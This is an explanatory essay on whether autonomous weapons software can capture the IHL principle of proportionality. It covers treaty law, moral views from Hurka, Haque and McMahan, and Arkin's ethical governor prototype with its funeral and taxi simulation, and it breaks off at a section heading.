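# Can Targeting Rules Written into Autonomous Weapons Capture Proportionality?

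## What does the law require when an attack may harm civilians?

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how wars are fought, whichever side started them. It allows an army to attack a lawful target knowing that civilians will probably die, as long as the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the expected military gain. Lawyers call this limit the principle of proportionality. The attack must also comply with the principle of distinction, which allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives.

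Some weapons now pick their own targets once a person has switched them on. Engineers have proposed writing the two principles into the software of such weapons, as conditions that must hold before a strike. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers disagree about whether the software could capture all of proportionality or only the part that somebody can specify in advance. The legal texts are fairly exact about most of the proportionality test, but they give no measure for its central term.

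### Weapons that select their own targets

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person has switched it on, can choose and attack targets with no more help from an operator. The definition covers weapons that an operator can watch and override. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find it among states, humanitarian organisations and scholars. They also criticise it as very broad. It covers landmines, as well as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and have existed for decades.

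The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes IHL, uses nearly the same definition and also explains how the weapons work. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape or radar emissions, and it strikes when the readings match a generalised "target profile". The weapon need not use artificial intelligence. The definition excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target a person has already chosen, and software that only advises a human.

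Close-in weapon systems are a familiar example of autonomous weapons. They are rapid-firing guns, mostly on warships, that detect and shoot down incoming missiles. Some loitering munitions also qualify. These are flying bombs that circle over an area until their sensors find a matching target, such as an enemy radar, and then dive on it. The ICRC describes present use as fairly limited. Militaries generally aim such weapons at missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Under those conditions proportionality seldom limits their use, since there is little civilian harm to weigh. The ICRC also reports growing military interest in using them against more kinds of targets and in more situations, where proportionality matters more.

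### The treaty texts

The main provisions are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank usually meets the first condition by its nature, but a hotel meets it only while it serves the enemy's forces, for instance as a billet.

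Under the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b), an attack is indiscriminate if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 uses the same test to set duties for those carrying out attacks and those planning them. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must refrain from launching it if they should expect excessive harm (Article 57(2)(a)(iii)). Even after that decision, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive (Article 57(2)(b)).

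Article 57(2)(a)(ii) also requires planners to take all feasible precautions to avoid civilian harm, and in any event to minimise it. Harm that is not excessive can therefore still be unlawful if the attacker could feasibly have spared people by choosing a different weapon or time.

The Protocol binds the states that have joined it, but the principle of proportionality also applies beyond them. In *Customary International Humanitarian Law*, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005) list proportionality as Rule 14 of customary law, which arises from the settled practice of states. They find that the rule applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

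### When a disproportionate attack is also a crime

A commander can break the Protocol without committing a war crime. The *Rome Statute*, the treaty under which the International Criminal Court tries individuals, sets a higher threshold. The accused must have launched the attack intentionally, knowing that it would cause civilian harm (or severe, widespread and long-term damage to the environment) that would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage anticipated.

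The word "clearly" excludes close cases from criminal liability, so a strike that most officers would think somewhat excessive violates IHL but is hard to prosecute. The word "overall" broadens the military advantage that counts. According to a note in the International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes*, which guides the judges in applying the statute, the advantage need not arise near the target or soon after the strike, provided the accused could foresee it. A defendant can thus point to benefits elsewhere in the campaign. There is a long-standing controversy over how far the Protocol's own wording already allows this. Several states insist on measuring the advantage from an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that form one concerted attack, but holds that even such an attack must be a finite event with defined limits.

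Another note in the *Elements of Crimes* requires the prosecutor to show that the accused personally made the value judgment this crime involves, though most crimes involving a value judgment carry no such requirement. The court assesses that judgment on the information available at the time. The crime covers only wars between states, because the statute's list of crimes in internal conflicts contains no equivalent.

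None of this loosens the rule for armies. In 2016, the ICRC and Université Laval convened about twenty specialists in Quebec to discuss proportionality. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gisel, 2018) records their agreement that the standard under IHL is "excessive" and that "clearly excessive" applies only in criminal law. A weapon built to the criminal threshold may therefore lawfully be denied to any army that wants to obey the Protocol.

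### Three steps

Lawyers usually take the test apart before applying it. Zając (2023), in *AWS Compliance with the Ethical Principle of Proportionality*, follows the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso in dividing it into three steps:

1. Estimate the incidental civilian harm.
2. Assess the military advantage.
3. Decide whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage.

The attacker first predicts what a particular weapon will do to the people and buildings around a particular target at a particular time. This prediction includes indirect harm that the attacker can reasonably foresee. Zając argues that if a strike on a bridge will also knock out the power station next to it, the estimate should include the patients who die in the blackout, though he concedes that some lawyers read the present law more narrowly.

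The second step is also a prediction, but about the military advantage the attack will bring in the war. That advantage must be "concrete and direct", which the ICRC reads as substantial and relatively close, excluding speculative gains. It also depends on the wider military situation, so destroying two identical objects may bring very different advantages.

Unlike the first two steps, the third requires a judgment that facts alone cannot settle. Someone who knew exactly how many civilians would die and what the army would gain would still have to decide whether the deaths were excessive relative to the gain. Lives and military positions have no common unit, and the treaties provide neither a numerical limit nor a rate for converting one into the other.

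### What the attacker knew, and what a reasonable commander would have done

The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that the law judges a commander's decision on the information reasonably available at the time, not on later discoveries. If a family unforeseeably walks into the blast area, their deaths do not make the strike unlawful. Shelling a full market to hit one soldier is disproportionate even if the shells happen not to explode. Commanders also cannot excuse an attack by saying they did not check, because Article 57 requires planners to do everything feasible to verify their targets.

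The test for proportionality is how a hypothetical reasonable person would judge the attack. After NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, a committee advising the prosecutor of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed using the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". According to Gisel's summary of its report, the committee accepted that officers with different training, combat experience and national histories may disagree in close cases, but thought that many would still agree on when harm is plainly out of proportion. The tribunal's judges used a similar test in 2003 in the case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

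Such a test lets a court compare a commander's decision with something other than the commander's own opinion of it. One scholar, however, would accept the reasonable commander only if the law defined that figure "in more civilian terms". Some of the experts in Quebec thought the assessment inherently subjective, while others replied that the law cannot possibly prescribe a subjective evaluation. The criticism most relevant to software is that reasonableness cannot be the sole criterion, or the law "would not provide much of a standard". Research discussed at the meeting found that people with military expertise can react to similar scenarios in radically different ways.

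### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit is a rule because the legislator has decided in advance what the law allows, and a police officer needs only a reading from a speed gun to apply it. An instruction to drive with care is a standard because the driver, and perhaps later a judge, must work out what care meant on that road in that weather. Rules are predictable and easy to apply, but they work badly in situations their drafters did not foresee, as a speed limit does in thick fog. Standards adapt to the situation but are less consistent, because two honest people may apply the same one differently. The difference is one of degree, and many laws mix the two.

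*Additional Protocol I* also mixes rules with provisions that require judgment. The ban on reprisals against civilians is close to a pure rule, as is the presumption that a house or school, in case of doubt, is not serving the enemy's military action. The definition of a military objective is less like a rule, because deciding what counts as a "definite military advantage" requires judgment about the circumstances at the time.

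Lawyers usually class proportionality as a standard because it depends on the word "excessive", which the treaty leaves undefined. Wright (2012), in *"Excessive" Ambiguity*, recounts asking a panel at a 2007 training course for US Army lawyers whether there was any consensus on what the word meant. An Israeli military planner, an ICRC legal adviser and an American commentator gave answers ranging from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was merely unreasonable. A commander who adopted one of these thresholds could lawfully order strikes that a commander who adopted another would have to refuse.

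Military manuals help only with extreme cases, and most of the examples Gisel collects from them are obvious. Bombarding a village because of a single sniper is disproportionate, while bombing an ammunition dump is proportionate even if a farmer is ploughing the field beside it. An example from Israel's High Court is more instructive because the target stays the same while the weapon changes. The court reasoned that soldiers may shoot back at a sniper firing from his porch even if a civilian is harmed, but may not bomb the building from the air and harm scores of residents and passers-by.

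There are few international judgments on proportionality, and they show how much depends on the facts about both civilian harm and military advantage. In the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the tribunal's trial judges found the shelling of an apartment belonging to Milan Martić, an enemy leader, disproportionate. The appeal judges objected that the finding lacked a concrete assessment of the military advantage. Commentators also disagree about how to treat attacks whose proportionality is in doubt. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, civilian interests should prevail where there is reason for hesitation. The legal philosopher Adil Haque, whom Zając cites, reads the present law as permitting the attack in doubtful cases, but thinks morality forbids it.

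### A radar vehicle beside an apartment block

In a hypothetical case, a commander wants to clear a route for her aircraft, so she launches a loitering munition to search a district for the vehicle that carries the enemy's air-defence radar. The target profile combines the radar's emissions with the vehicle's outline. The crew moves the vehicle often, sometimes parking it in an open field and sometimes at the kerb beside an apartment block.

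In the ICRC's casebook on the law of war, the proportionality test comes after checks on whether the weapon and then the target are lawful. The ICRC counts military radars as military objectives by nature, which makes them about as clear a target as the law recognises. A radar parked beside the block is still a military objective, because under Article 51(7) civilians may not serve as a shield for military objectives. An enemy who puts the vehicle there to use the residents as a shield breaks the law. But under Article 51(8) the attacker's own duties still apply, so harm to the residents counts in full when judging proportionality.

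The commander, or her staff, now estimates the harm. In the open field there may be almost none. At the kerb it depends on the warhead, the strength of the walls, the time of day, whether the residents have fled or are asleep in the front rooms, and whether a gas main runs under the street.

She next asks what destroying the radar would gain. The gain is large if her aircraft will fly through that sky tonight and no other radar covers it. It is smaller if a second radar covers the same sky or the raid is cancelled. The ICRC gives a similar example, in which loitering weapons are sent against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system. It allows the commander to assess each strike's advantage in light of that larger attack.

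Then she must decide whether the harm is excessive. With the vehicle in the field, the answer is easy because there is almost no civilian harm to weigh. With the vehicle at the kerb, a household asleep and a raid about to begin, competent and fair-minded officers might well disagree, and more facts about the building or the radar might not settle the disagreement. Even an officer who found the harm acceptable would have to ask whether the munition could wait for the vehicle to drive off, because the duty to minimise harm applies even when the harm is not excessive.

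Unlike an officer aiming a single missile, she also does not know at launch whether the munition will find the vehicle in the field or at the kerb, or whether the raid will still be on when it does. Without a radio link, nobody can call the munition off if a school bus pulls up beside the radar. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with such a weapon begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, and that she must therefore be satisfied beforehand that every strike the munition might make, anywhere in its search area and at any time during its flight, would be proportionate.

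## What does proportionality ask for beyond the wording of the rule?

Suppose an army launches many munitions like the one in the radar case. They strike radars in open fields but don't strike when doing so would kill too many people in nearby buildings. No fair-minded officer reviewing the results would call any strike excessive. Some lawyers would say that the army had fully respected proportionality. Others would object that nobody weighed the residents' lives against the military gain, and that the principle requires somebody to do so.

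The two groups have different ideas of what it would take to capture the normative content of proportionality, meaning everything the principle requires of people who fight. One could ask for any of four things, each of which adds to those before it:

1. The weapon makes the right strikes.
2. It makes them for the right reasons.
3. Someone deliberates on the particular case.
4. The decision responds to considerations that nobody listed in advance.

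Munitions could make the right decision by luck. If their sensors cannot pick out a vehicle against a concrete wall, they will never strike beside an apartment block, but the residents' presence will have played no part in sparing them. To act for the right reasons, the munitions would have to hold off because people live there, for instance because the software estimated the deaths and found them above a limit. Even then, nobody would have thought about this building on this evening. A staff officer could do that by looking at the image, asking whether the residents had fled and weighing their lives against tonight's raid. But an officer who worked through a fixed checklist would miss anything outside it. If the radar crew had left the vehicle to pull residents out of a burning flat, many officers who saw this would wait, though hardly any planner would have listed it as a reason to.

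On the legal-rule account, an attacker respects proportionality whenever the attack meets the conditions stated in the law. If those conditions include the duties to verify targets and take precautions, people who hold this view require nothing more. They may also value deliberation and alertness to the unexpected, but only because these help attacks meet the conditions, and they would give up both for a machine whose attacks met the conditions more often.

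On the judgment-based account, proportionality also requires someone to deliberate about the particular case and answer for the result. Most versions also require that this person be free to consider factors nobody listed, because someone restricted to a list is not free to judge the case. Someone who judges this way also acts for the right reasons, since an officer who weighs the residents' lives and holds fire does so because of those lives. Some philosophers think lacking the right reasons is objectionable in itself, even in a machine that never errs.

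### A condition on attacks or a way of deciding

The wording of Article 51 suits the legal-rule account. It describes a kind of attack, one that may be expected to cause excessive harm, without mentioning how anyone should reach the decision. A lawyer can admit that "excessive" is vague and that officers will dispute close cases, and still hold that the expected harm either is excessive or is not. The natural next step is to compare how often people and machines comply with the rule, as Trabucco and Heller (2022) do in *Beyond the Ban*. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt likewise makes compliance the test. Human Rights Watch had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, arguing among other things that they could not meet legal standards. Schmitt replied that if this were true, customary law would already make the weapons unlawful.

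Woodcock (2023) thinks that such comparisons misdescribe the law. The article concerns software that advises commanders, but its central argument is about proportionality itself. Woodcock accepts that IHL aims to limit the effects of war, but argues that it does so partly through standards that require a certain quality of decision-making from commanders and the staff and lawyers who advise them. In Woodcock's view, asking whether a machine "complies better" treats a program's output as equivalent to a human judgment. Woodcock sees that judgment as shared, because modern armies spread targeting decisions across many people.

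The proportionality judgment depends on context, so someone must decide which circumstances are relevant before weighing them, such as whether the people near a target are taking part in the fighting. It is also social, because "reasonable" gets its meaning from training, experience and a continuing practice of making and defending such decisions. Reasonable commanders may disagree, but only within a range their profession would recognise. The judgment also involves valuing human life, which Woodcock thinks people can do because they are sentient and mortal themselves.

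*Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* (2014) also criticises treating proportionality as a question that an algorithm or a tit-for-tat calculation could settle. Its example is John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, who asked during the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah whether Israel was entitled only to kidnap two Hezbollah operatives and fire a couple of rockets. The legal test does not involve matching the enemy's attacks.

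Of Woodcock's three features, the contextual one is compatible with the legal-rule account, because its supporters can agree that context matters and ask for better sensors and more facts. The social feature is harder to reconcile with that account. If the meaning of "reasonable" depends on officers continuing to make these decisions, an army that handed most of them to software would slowly lose the standard it was trying to apply. Woodcock bases the moral feature partly on the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" where no treaty covers their situation. Woodcock uses the clause only as a guide to interpretation, and the International Court of Justice was unwilling to find even nuclear weapons unlawful based on it alone.

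Proportionality can be a standard without requiring somebody to deliberate every time. A motorist can drive with care out of habit, without deliberating, and a court would judge only the driving. The better evidence for Woodcock's reading is that the law puts the duties on people. Article 57 addresses those who plan or decide upon an attack, and commanders remain responsible for the assessment whatever equipment they use. In 2023 seven states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons that take a similar approach. Under these articles, an army applying proportionality would have to consider which civilians might be present in the area while the weapon operates, and how well the weapon performs. But a commander could do this before launch for a whole area at once. States have not agreed that the law requires a human decision for each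 target.

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, look outside IHL for the missing duty, to administrative law. In many countries, an official who should consider applications individually may not reject them all under a blanket policy. Doing so is unlawful even towards an applicant who would have lost anyway. Lieblich and Benvenisti see modern warfare as states exercising executive power against individuals, so they want the same duty of proper discretion to apply to it. They conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful. This is the clearest legal argument that an attacker owes deliberation to the people at risk, whatever the outcome. But it depends on the premise that a state owes enemy civilians the kind of duties it owes people under its own administration. They offer this as a new way of looking at the problem, and an army lawyer could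 accept every article of the Protocol without accepting this premise.

### Soldiers' lives against civilians' lives

Moral philosophers have argued more about which attacks are right than about how attackers should decide, and several would forbid attacks that the law allows. Much of the argument concerns the attacker's own soldiers. *Do Soldiers' Lives Matter?* (2012) describes a typical dilemma, in which an army can attack from the air and probably kill more civilians, or send in ground troops and probably lose more soldiers.

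In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka (2005) imagines a father who can save his daughter from an attacker only by throwing a grenade that will also kill a bystander. Hurka thinks the father may throw it, even if it would kill somewhat more than one bystander, because he is not aiming at them. Similarly, he thinks a government may show some preference for its own civilians over the enemy's when it kills enemy civilians only as a side effect.

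Hurka thinks an army has reason to favour its own soldiers over enemy civilians, because the soldiers are fellow citizens and a responsible commander regards them almost as family. But soldiers are also legitimate targets, and those who volunteered accepted a risk of death that enemy civilians did not. Hurka finds no deeper value by which to compare these considerations, and neither seems to him clearly weightier, so he treats them as cancelling out. On his view, an army must therefore give its soldiers' lives and enemy civilians' lives roughly equal weight. Killing 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers need not be wrong, since nobody can compare that precisely, but an attack is wrong if it kills significantly more civilians than the number of soldiers it saves.

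Zając applies the ratio to a case from the military lawyer Gary Solis. An American captain was under fire and had two wounded men. After trying other ways to drive the occupants out of a building, he fired missiles into it, knowing that a mother and her child were inside. Hurka's view allows the strike if the wounded men would otherwise have died. If two mothers and four children had been inside, the captain would have had to try something more dangerous or let his men die.

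Hurka also criticizes NATO's 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia. The aircraft flew above 15,000 feet, which kept them out of reach of anti-aircraft fire but made their bombing somewhat less accurate. Pilots looking for targets by eye from that height bombed a convoy of refugees, killing 70 to 75 of them. The committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor concluded that flying so high was not a war crime. Hurka thinks this is probably correct, given how vague the legal definitions are, but he finds it hard to believe that flying lower on occasion, especially when identifying targets by eye, would have led to more NATO deaths than it prevented among civilians. The committee's conclusion does not settle whether the practice complied with IHL, since the threshold for a war crime is higher than for a violation.

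Other writers disagree about the ratio. Bohrer and Osiel survey the debate in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*. David Luban, whose position is close to Hurka's, values soldiers and civilians equally. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, writing on Israel's code of military ethics, put the safety of soldiers first, while Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer give priority to civilians of any nationality. Walzer admired Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War, and thought fighting well required what he did. Richards shouted a warning before throwing grenades into cellars where civilians might be sheltering, although any Germans inside could have come out shooting.

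Hurka's result depends on his own sense that two different considerations weigh about the same, and a reader who weighs them differently will get a different ratio. It also covers only attacks whose benefit is saving soldiers, so it gives no figure for capturing a hill or destroying a radar. Hurka denies that anyone can apply the conditions mechanically. But he thinks proportionality can still be measured roughly, because some attacks are plainly disproportionate by any sensible weighting.

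### Doubtful attacks

Adil Haque reads the law as permitting attacks of doubtful proportionality, but he thinks the moral presumption is against them. In a passage from his 2017 book, quoted by Zając, he calls harming civilians "wrong unless it is proportionate" and concludes that soldiers should refrain from any attack that is not clearly proportionate.

The argument depends on who needs a justification. Someone about to kill a bystander needs a good reason, and being unsure whether the killing would be excessive is not one. In a criminal trial, by contrast, the prosecution has to prove its case and the defendant benefits from any doubt. That rule is sensible for trials, but it doesn't give a soldier who is unsure a reason to fire.

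Haque's standard could rule out many attacks in towns, including attacks by armies defending their own country. Research discussed at the Quebec meeting found that competent officers often react to the same scenario in very different ways, which would make many such attacks doubtful. Someone who accepts the standard has to accept this result or explain how much disagreement it takes to make an attack doubtful. Zając does not think the standard would be a problem for users of autonomous weapons in the settings he proposes, such as areas without civilians. He expects a weapon that meets the current legal standard in those settings to meet Haque's as well.

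### Gains for an unjust cause

The philosopher Jeff McMahan questions the military advantage itself. In *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, he summarizes for lawyers a position he has defended in *Killing in War* (2009) and elsewhere. He starts from the premise that killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack can be justified only as the lesser evil, which means that their deaths must prevent something substantially worse.

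McMahan tests whether military advantage could play that role by imagining two matching scales, one for civilian harm and one for military advantage. An attack would be proportionate only if its advantage *a* exceeded its harm *h* by at least a set margin *k*, that is, only if *a* − *h* ≥ *k*.

This formula gives the same answer in every war. Suppose an attack in the Falklands War, which Britain and Argentina fought over a group of islands in 1982, would have raised Britain's chance of victory by one percent but killed too many civilians to be proportionate. Under the formula, an attack that killed as many civilians and raised the Allies' chance of defeating Hitler by one percent would also have been disproportionate. McMahan finds this clearly mistaken, and Hurka also holds that an army could permissibly cause more destruction against Nazi Germany than in the Falklands.

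The law is meant to bind both sides equally. Repairing the formula by making a unit of advantage worth more in a more important war would conflict with that aim, because the side with the better cause could then lawfully kill more civilians than its enemy.

McMahan's deeper objection is that military advantage is worth only as much as the goal it serves. If an army is fighting to conquer a neighbour, an advantage makes a bad outcome more likely, and one bad effect cannot make up for another. On McMahan's view, destroying a single tank would not justify an aggressor's soldier in even bruising a civilian, let alone killing a hundred. He allows rare exceptions, such as attacks that stop soldiers on the just side from committing wrongs.

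Traditional just war theorists reject this. According to Lazar's *Just War Theory*, their view, dominant since Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), is that combatants may target one another whatever they are fighting for, even when they foresee harming some civilians. To defend that view against McMahan, they have to explain what good could come of an aggressor's military advantage that would outweigh a civilian's death. They can appeal to the value of having rules that both sides will keep, but that is a reason for the law to permit the attack, and it doesn't identify any good that compensates for the civilian's death.

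### A lawful strike that fails the moral tests

In the earlier example of the radar vehicle at the kerb, the commander expects a strike to kill six residents. If she does not strike, her aircraft will take a longer route to the same objective and two more of her airmen will probably die. The enemy has a spare radar, so the strike would bring little other benefit. She has already ruled out waiting and using a smaller warhead. She asks several competent officers, who disagree about whether six deaths would be excessive.

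Destroying an air-defence radar and protecting aircrew are ordinary military gains, and a court would struggle to show that no reasonable commander could have accepted the harm. The strike is lawful on Haque's reading of the law. It still fails Hurka's ratio, because six civilians die to save two soldiers, and it fails Haque's own moral standard, because the officers' disagreement leaves its proportionality in doubt. A lawyer who follows the ICRC's 1987 commentary would resolve that doubt in favour of the residents, and so would find the strike unlawful as well as wrong by Haque's moral standard.

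If the strike would kill only two residents, it satisfies Hurka's ratio, but the officers may still disagree about it, in which case Haque forbids it. If it would only bruise one resident, every officer will accept it, and so will Haque. McMahan would call even this strike disproportionate if the commander's army is invading its neighbour, because he also considers what the war is for.

The moral tests proposed by Hurka, Haque and McMahan change which strikes count as right, but they don't require anyone to deliberate at the time of the strike. Woodcock, Lieblich and Benvenisti add requirements on how people decide. An engineer could try to meet Haque's test by programming the weapon to hold fire well short of the legal limit. No comparable adjustment would meet McMahan's test, because it depends on whether the war is just, and that can differ even when the radar data, the building and the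 number of dead are the same. A government fighting an unjust war is also unlikely to build weapons that hold fire for that reason.

### Why the law allows more

If the law adopted McMahan's principle, almost every attack by an aggressor's soldiers that harmed civilians would be illegal. McMahan describes the consequences that many lawyers fear. Soldiers who break the law simply by fighting may see no reason to prefer an attack that kills two civilians to one that kills two hundred. Courts could not try so many people, and most defendants could plead duress or honest ignorance. Soldiers who expected severe punishment might also keep fighting when they would otherwise surrender.

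Hurka adds that both sides often believe their cause is just, so a law that treated them differently might make wars more destructive. He accepts McMahan's point as a matter of morality but thinks the law is probably best as it is.

Uncertainty is a separate reason for leniency in close cases. Bohrer and Osiel point out that attackers often cannot foresee either the civilian harm or the military gain because war is so unpredictable, and that reasonable commanders weigh the two differently even when the facts are fairly clear.

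McMahan doubts that the present rule restrains aggressors much, since there have been no serious prosecutions for breaking it. Under his own principle, an aggressor's soldier who thought his cause just would weigh civilian deaths against the good he imagined he was doing, and might hold back more than he does now. A soldier who knew his cause was unjust would have even more reason to hold back. McMahan admits that this is an empirical question and offers no evidence about how soldiers would behave. He also concedes that courts could not enforce his principle impartially, and tentatively suggests making it illegal, but not punishable, to fight in an unjust war.

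Haque has looked for a measure that both sides could use and that consists of something valuable. He proposes that civilian harm is proportionate only when the attack spares the attacker's own soldiers and civilians considerably more harm before the war ends. McMahan considers a similar proposal, limited to harm that the attack prevents immediately, and objects that saving an aggressor's soldiers helps them continue their aggression. The same objection applies to Haque's version, but he can reply by appealing to his account of why soldiers should obey the law of war. He believes that soldiers will more reliably do what they morally ought to do if they try to follow the law than if they rely on their own judgment. A simple rule that both sides can follow could therefore be worth obeying even if it is morally imperfect.

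The political theorist Christopher Finlay thinks Haque asks too much of the law. He argues that soldiers who refuse any moral guidance from outside the law risk doing wrong that the law permits. They sometimes need to judge for themselves, for instance, whether to obey a legal duty to fight.

IHL leaves room for that judgment because it permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, base their case against autonomous weapons on this freedom. They argue that even weapons that followed the rules better than people do would lack the human capacity to go beyond what the rules require, though they accept that critics cannot rule out that machines will one day comply with IHL. An officer who sees the radar crew at the burning flat may be legally free to fire, but is also free not to. A munition that strikes whenever the legal conditions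 are met carries out each permitted attack as if the law required it.

This gives armies a reason to keep people in control, but it does not show that the munition has misapplied proportionality, since the strike the officer would have chosen not to make might well have been proportionate. Designers can also set limits stricter than the law's, but they would have to choose them before launch and could make an exception for a crew rescuing residents from a fire only if somebody had thought of that case beforehand.

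## How have engineers written proportionality into software?

To make a weapon obey the proportionality rule, engineers must define "excessive" in terms a computer can evaluate before each strike. One way is to sort harm and advantage into a few levels and look up which combinations are acceptable. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues did this in their "ethical governor", which they designed and prototyped between 2007 and 2009 with funding from the US Army Research Office. In 2023, three researchers in the Netherlands proposed giving harm and advantage numerical scores and comparing their ratio with a limit. Both designs are meant only to ensure that strikes meet the legal conditions, which is all the legal-rule account requires.

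### A governor for lethal force

The governor is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the robot's ordinary control software, which proposes actions, and the hardware that carries them out. It checks only proposals to use lethal force. Arkin's group writes a proposed response as ρ and the set of ethical lethal responses as P_l-ethical. If ρ is in that set, the governor lets it through. Otherwise it substitutes the null response, so the robot holds fire, and reports to the operator and the mission-planning software which constraint blocked ρ.

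The governor needs four inputs: the proposed response, a description of the surroundings from the robot's sensors, the stored constraints, and any further intelligence from the military's network. The sensor software assigns each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty λ. Before the mission, planners set a threshold τ for each class. If a target's λ is below τ, the robot may not fire at it but may move to get a better view. The designers assume that sensors will eventually distinguish targets reliably enough for this to work.

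Each encoded constraint is a record with several fields. One field marks it as a prohibition or an obligation, others give its legal origin and a plain English description, and another lets an operator override it by switching it off. The computer evaluates only the field with a formula in propositional logic, which joins true-or-false statements with words such as AND. Constraints from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires "two-key" permission. Short-term memory holds the current mission's rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may or must fire.

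One prohibition in the prototype protects cultural property. Its description forbids attacks on buildings dedicated to religion, art or science, but its formula, TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark, applies whenever the robot has identified a target near a landmark. The formula therefore also protects soldiers camped beside a museum, and someone has to decide how many metres count as near. The designers replaced the legal rule with this broader one to get a condition that a computer could check. The change may prevent some lawful attacks, but it puts no civilians at risk.

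Each time the control software proposes to fire, the governor turns the incoming data into statements such as "the target is within the kill zone". It then checks the active prohibitions, and any that applies stops the strike. If none applies, the strike still needs at least one applicable obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. The robot therefore never fires just because the law permits it. This partly answers Shany and Shereshevsky's complaint that a machine would carry out every permitted attack, but whoever wrote the orders exercised that discretion before anyone had seen the target.

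### Choosing a weapon and an aim point

A proposal that passes these checks goes to a proportionality routine, which can change the weapon and the position from which the robot releases it:

1. Select the weapon most likely to neutralise the target.
2. Go through the release positions from which that weapon would do so, and discard any that would violate a prohibition, for instance by damaging a hospital.
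3. Estimate the "carnage" at each remaining position, and keep the position with the least.
4. If that much carnage is acceptable given the target's military necessity, fire. If not, repeat the search with a less effective weapon, and hold fire once no weapons are left.

The carnage estimate combines structural damage with casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops. Taken literally, this departs from the treaty, under which only civilian harm counts. But the designers rank positions by expected civilian casualties in their demonstration.

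The prototype used invented figures for each weapon. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, a Hellfire missile was 20 percent effective and endangered civilians within 20 feet, while a 500-pound GBU-12 bomb was 90 percent effective and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet. The routine tries the bomb first and stops at the first acceptable result, so if the bomb passes, the routine never compares the bomb's casualties with the missile's. Article 57's duty to minimise harm requires that comparison, even though a planner might have good reason to reject a missile that would probably fail.

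The routine uses a table to determine how much incidental civilian harm, which the designers call "collateral damage", is acceptable. The rows are five levels of military necessity, meaning the priority of the target, and the columns are no, low, medium and high collateral damage. The robot may cause no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. The designers describe these values as purely hypothetical.

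In this design the table determines what counts as excessive. Suppose the commander in the radar case rates the vehicle at level 4 because her aircraft fly tonight, and her staff expect a strike at the kerb to kill four residents. The robot fires if four deaths count as medium damage and holds fire if they count as high, but the table attaches no casualty figures to those words. At level 5 the robot fires in either case, because the table has no column beyond "high". Under the treaty, civilian harm can be excessive however valuable the target is, so an army using this table would need to add at least one more column.

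### A funeral and a taxi

Arkin's group tested the governor in a robot mission simulator. An unmanned aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flew a set route over two "kill zones", where it had permission to attack. Its control software proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. The designers set the military necessity of the targets at level 2.

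In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The prototype classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applied and the governor blocked the attack without running the proportionality routine.

In the other scenario, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The mission's orders required attacks on convoys and no prohibition ruled out the attack, so the governor searched for a position from which to release the bomb. It rejected positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital, because a separate prohibition protects hospitals. It also rejected positions from which the bomb would damage the apartment building, because level 2 did not allow that much harm. It chose a position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

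The scenarios show that software can veto a strike or move an aim point if someone supplies the constraints, a map and correct labels for everything on it. They can't show whether killing the people in the taxi would have been proportionate, because the designers had decided in advance how much harm an attack on a low-priority convoy could justify. The program applied their table correctly, so an officer who thought that destroying a few trucks didn't justify killing a taxi driver would have to change the table.

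Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, calls this work "very preliminary" and thinks it is too early to tell whether it will succeed. He pursued it because he believed robots could eventually behave better in battle than soldiers do. He lists several unsolved problems, including putting international law into a form that machines can use, telling combatants from civilians, and making clear who is responsible when a lethal machine goes on a mission.

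### Turning advantage and harm into scores

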